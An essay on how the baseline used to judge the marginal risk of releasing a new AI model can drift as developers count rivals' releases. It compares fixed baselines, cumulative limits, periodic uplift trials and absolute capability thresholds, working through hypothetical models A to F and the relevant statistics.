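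Mistakes are also harder to correct. Doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug, and a manufacturer can recall an unused implant, but nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Attackers can also choose among all the models they can get, so a dangerous model stays useful even if the next release is safer.

Medical researchers often can't ethically give seriously ill patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists, which is why they run non-inferiority trials. AI evaluators, by contrast, can include an internet-only group whenever they can afford one, because spending eight weeks growing cells with only a search engine doesn't harm volunteers. They can also run an archived model on a new benchmark cheaply, whereas medical researchers can't repeat a trial from ten years ago with the same patients.

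### When a rival has released a similar model

The baseline can drift faster when evaluators count models from every company. The definition of marginal risk from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy counts every released model, so any developer's release can move the baseline. Suppose four developers each release two models a year, and each model adds 3 points to the success rate with the best model available. The rate rises by 24 points in a year, though each developer has added only 6. The definition in the International AI Safety Report also allows existing models as the baseline, so it doesn't prevent this.

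Some companies' rules take rivals' releases into account. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the clause that lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the rewrite reported in August may change the clause.

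Anthropic requires its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any release decision that rests partly on marginal risk, but this rule doesn't limit how far risk can rise over several decisions.

The argument for such policies is that withholding help prevents little harm if attackers can get it elsewhere. Suppose anyone can download model F, and a company has an equally capable model. Very strict filters on the company's model would stop few attackers, because they could use F, but would block legitimate biologists. The company might do more good by giving software makers early access to its model, as the Princeton researchers suggest, so that they can find and fix security holes before attackers do.

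One objection is that one developer could relax its safeguards because a rival is careless, a second could then relax its own because the first did, and so on. If every company followed OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival, none could justify falling below the least careful one, but they could all move close to that level. OpenAI's other condition, that the change mustn't meaningfully increase overall risk, helps less than it seems to, because the rival's release has already raised the level from which OpenAI measures the increase.

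Another objection is that a second model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. Suppose each company catches and bans 80% of attackers before they get any useful help. With one service, 20% get through. If attackers can try three equally capable services, and each catches them independently, 49% get through at least one. Companies could reduce this figure by sharing information about the people they ban. A comparison of the models' capabilities would show no difference, so it would miss most of the added risk.

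A small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of completing a long project. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps, and novices succeed at each step 90% of the time with one model and 95% of the time with another. A test of single steps would show a gap of 5 points, but the chance of completing the whole project would rise from 12% to 36%. A release can therefore stay within a 5-point limit on single-step gains and still nearly triple the share of novices who finish.

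Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford favour more caution with open models. In 2024 comments to NIST, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, they advised developers not to publish the weights of models more capable than all existing ones. This would stop open models from advancing the frontier and slow the spread of new capabilities, but it wouldn't cap those capabilities, because the limit would rise whenever someone released a better closed model.

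### Ways to limit drift

The most direct remedy is to keep comparing new models with A. If no model may exceed A's success rate by more than 5 points, B passes at 28% and C fails at 31%. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends that researchers base margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. AI evaluators need to state the baseline's date and version and keep a working copy of A. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline, which is also fixed but harder to reconstruct than an archived model.

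A fixed baseline has drawbacks. Someone must keep testing A with current prompts and tools long after most people have stopped using it. If A's own risk was never acceptable, staying close to it won't make later models safe. And once anyone can download a model as capable as D, blocking the release of C may prevent little harm. Comparing C with A would still show how far risk had risen, but it would be a poor guide to what one more release would change.

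A limit on the cumulative increase leaves developers more room. They could add up to 5 points per release but no more than 10 points over A in total, so B, C and D would pass and E would fail. Evaluators should measure the total by comparing each new model directly with A, because adding up the measured steps also adds up their errors. With 200 people per group in each of five trials, the estimated increase from A to F would be 15 ± 20 points, which is compatible with no increase. A single trial of F against A with the same group size would give 15 ± 9 points and need 400 people instead of 2,000. The limit fails if a company can restart the count by naming a new starting model, or if a new company counts from its own first model, which may already be well above A.

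Periodic trials are cheaper than testing every small step because larger gains can be detected with fewer people. Detecting B's 3-point gain over A would take about 3,400 people per group, but detecting F's 15-point gain would take only about 150. Evaluators could use inexpensive tests for most releases and run a full trial every year or so, with groups using the internet alone, A and the newest model. The disadvantage is that a trial might detect a large gain only after it has happened. If E and F came out between two trials and their weights were public, the second trial could measure the rise in risk, but it would be too late to prevent it. A sudden jump on the inexpensive tests should trigger an early trial, much as large gains once triggered a comprehensive assessment at Anthropic.

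An absolute threshold doesn't need an earlier model as a baseline. If the limit is a 35% success rate, E crosses it at 37%, regardless of how earlier models scored. The same five researchers recommended using capability thresholds together with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. They considered capability thresholds easier to evaluate reliably and risk thresholds more principled. But they thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to decide releases directly, so developers should mainly use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. They also wanted developers to assess how close they were to crossing a threshold. In the example, developers would then have a warning at D, which is one point below the limit.

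Setting the threshold is difficult, and all models below it are treated alike. D gives novices 24 points of uplift over the internet, yet it passes just as a model that gives them none would. A threshold for a single model also doesn't reflect that ten companies now offer something like D, or that one of them has published the weights. The threshold can also rise over time, because a company that reaches its own after its rivals have passed theirs has a strong incentive to decide that the old number was too cautious. The company may be right, but it should have to show new evidence about the danger, since rivals going further is not evidence that 37% is safe.
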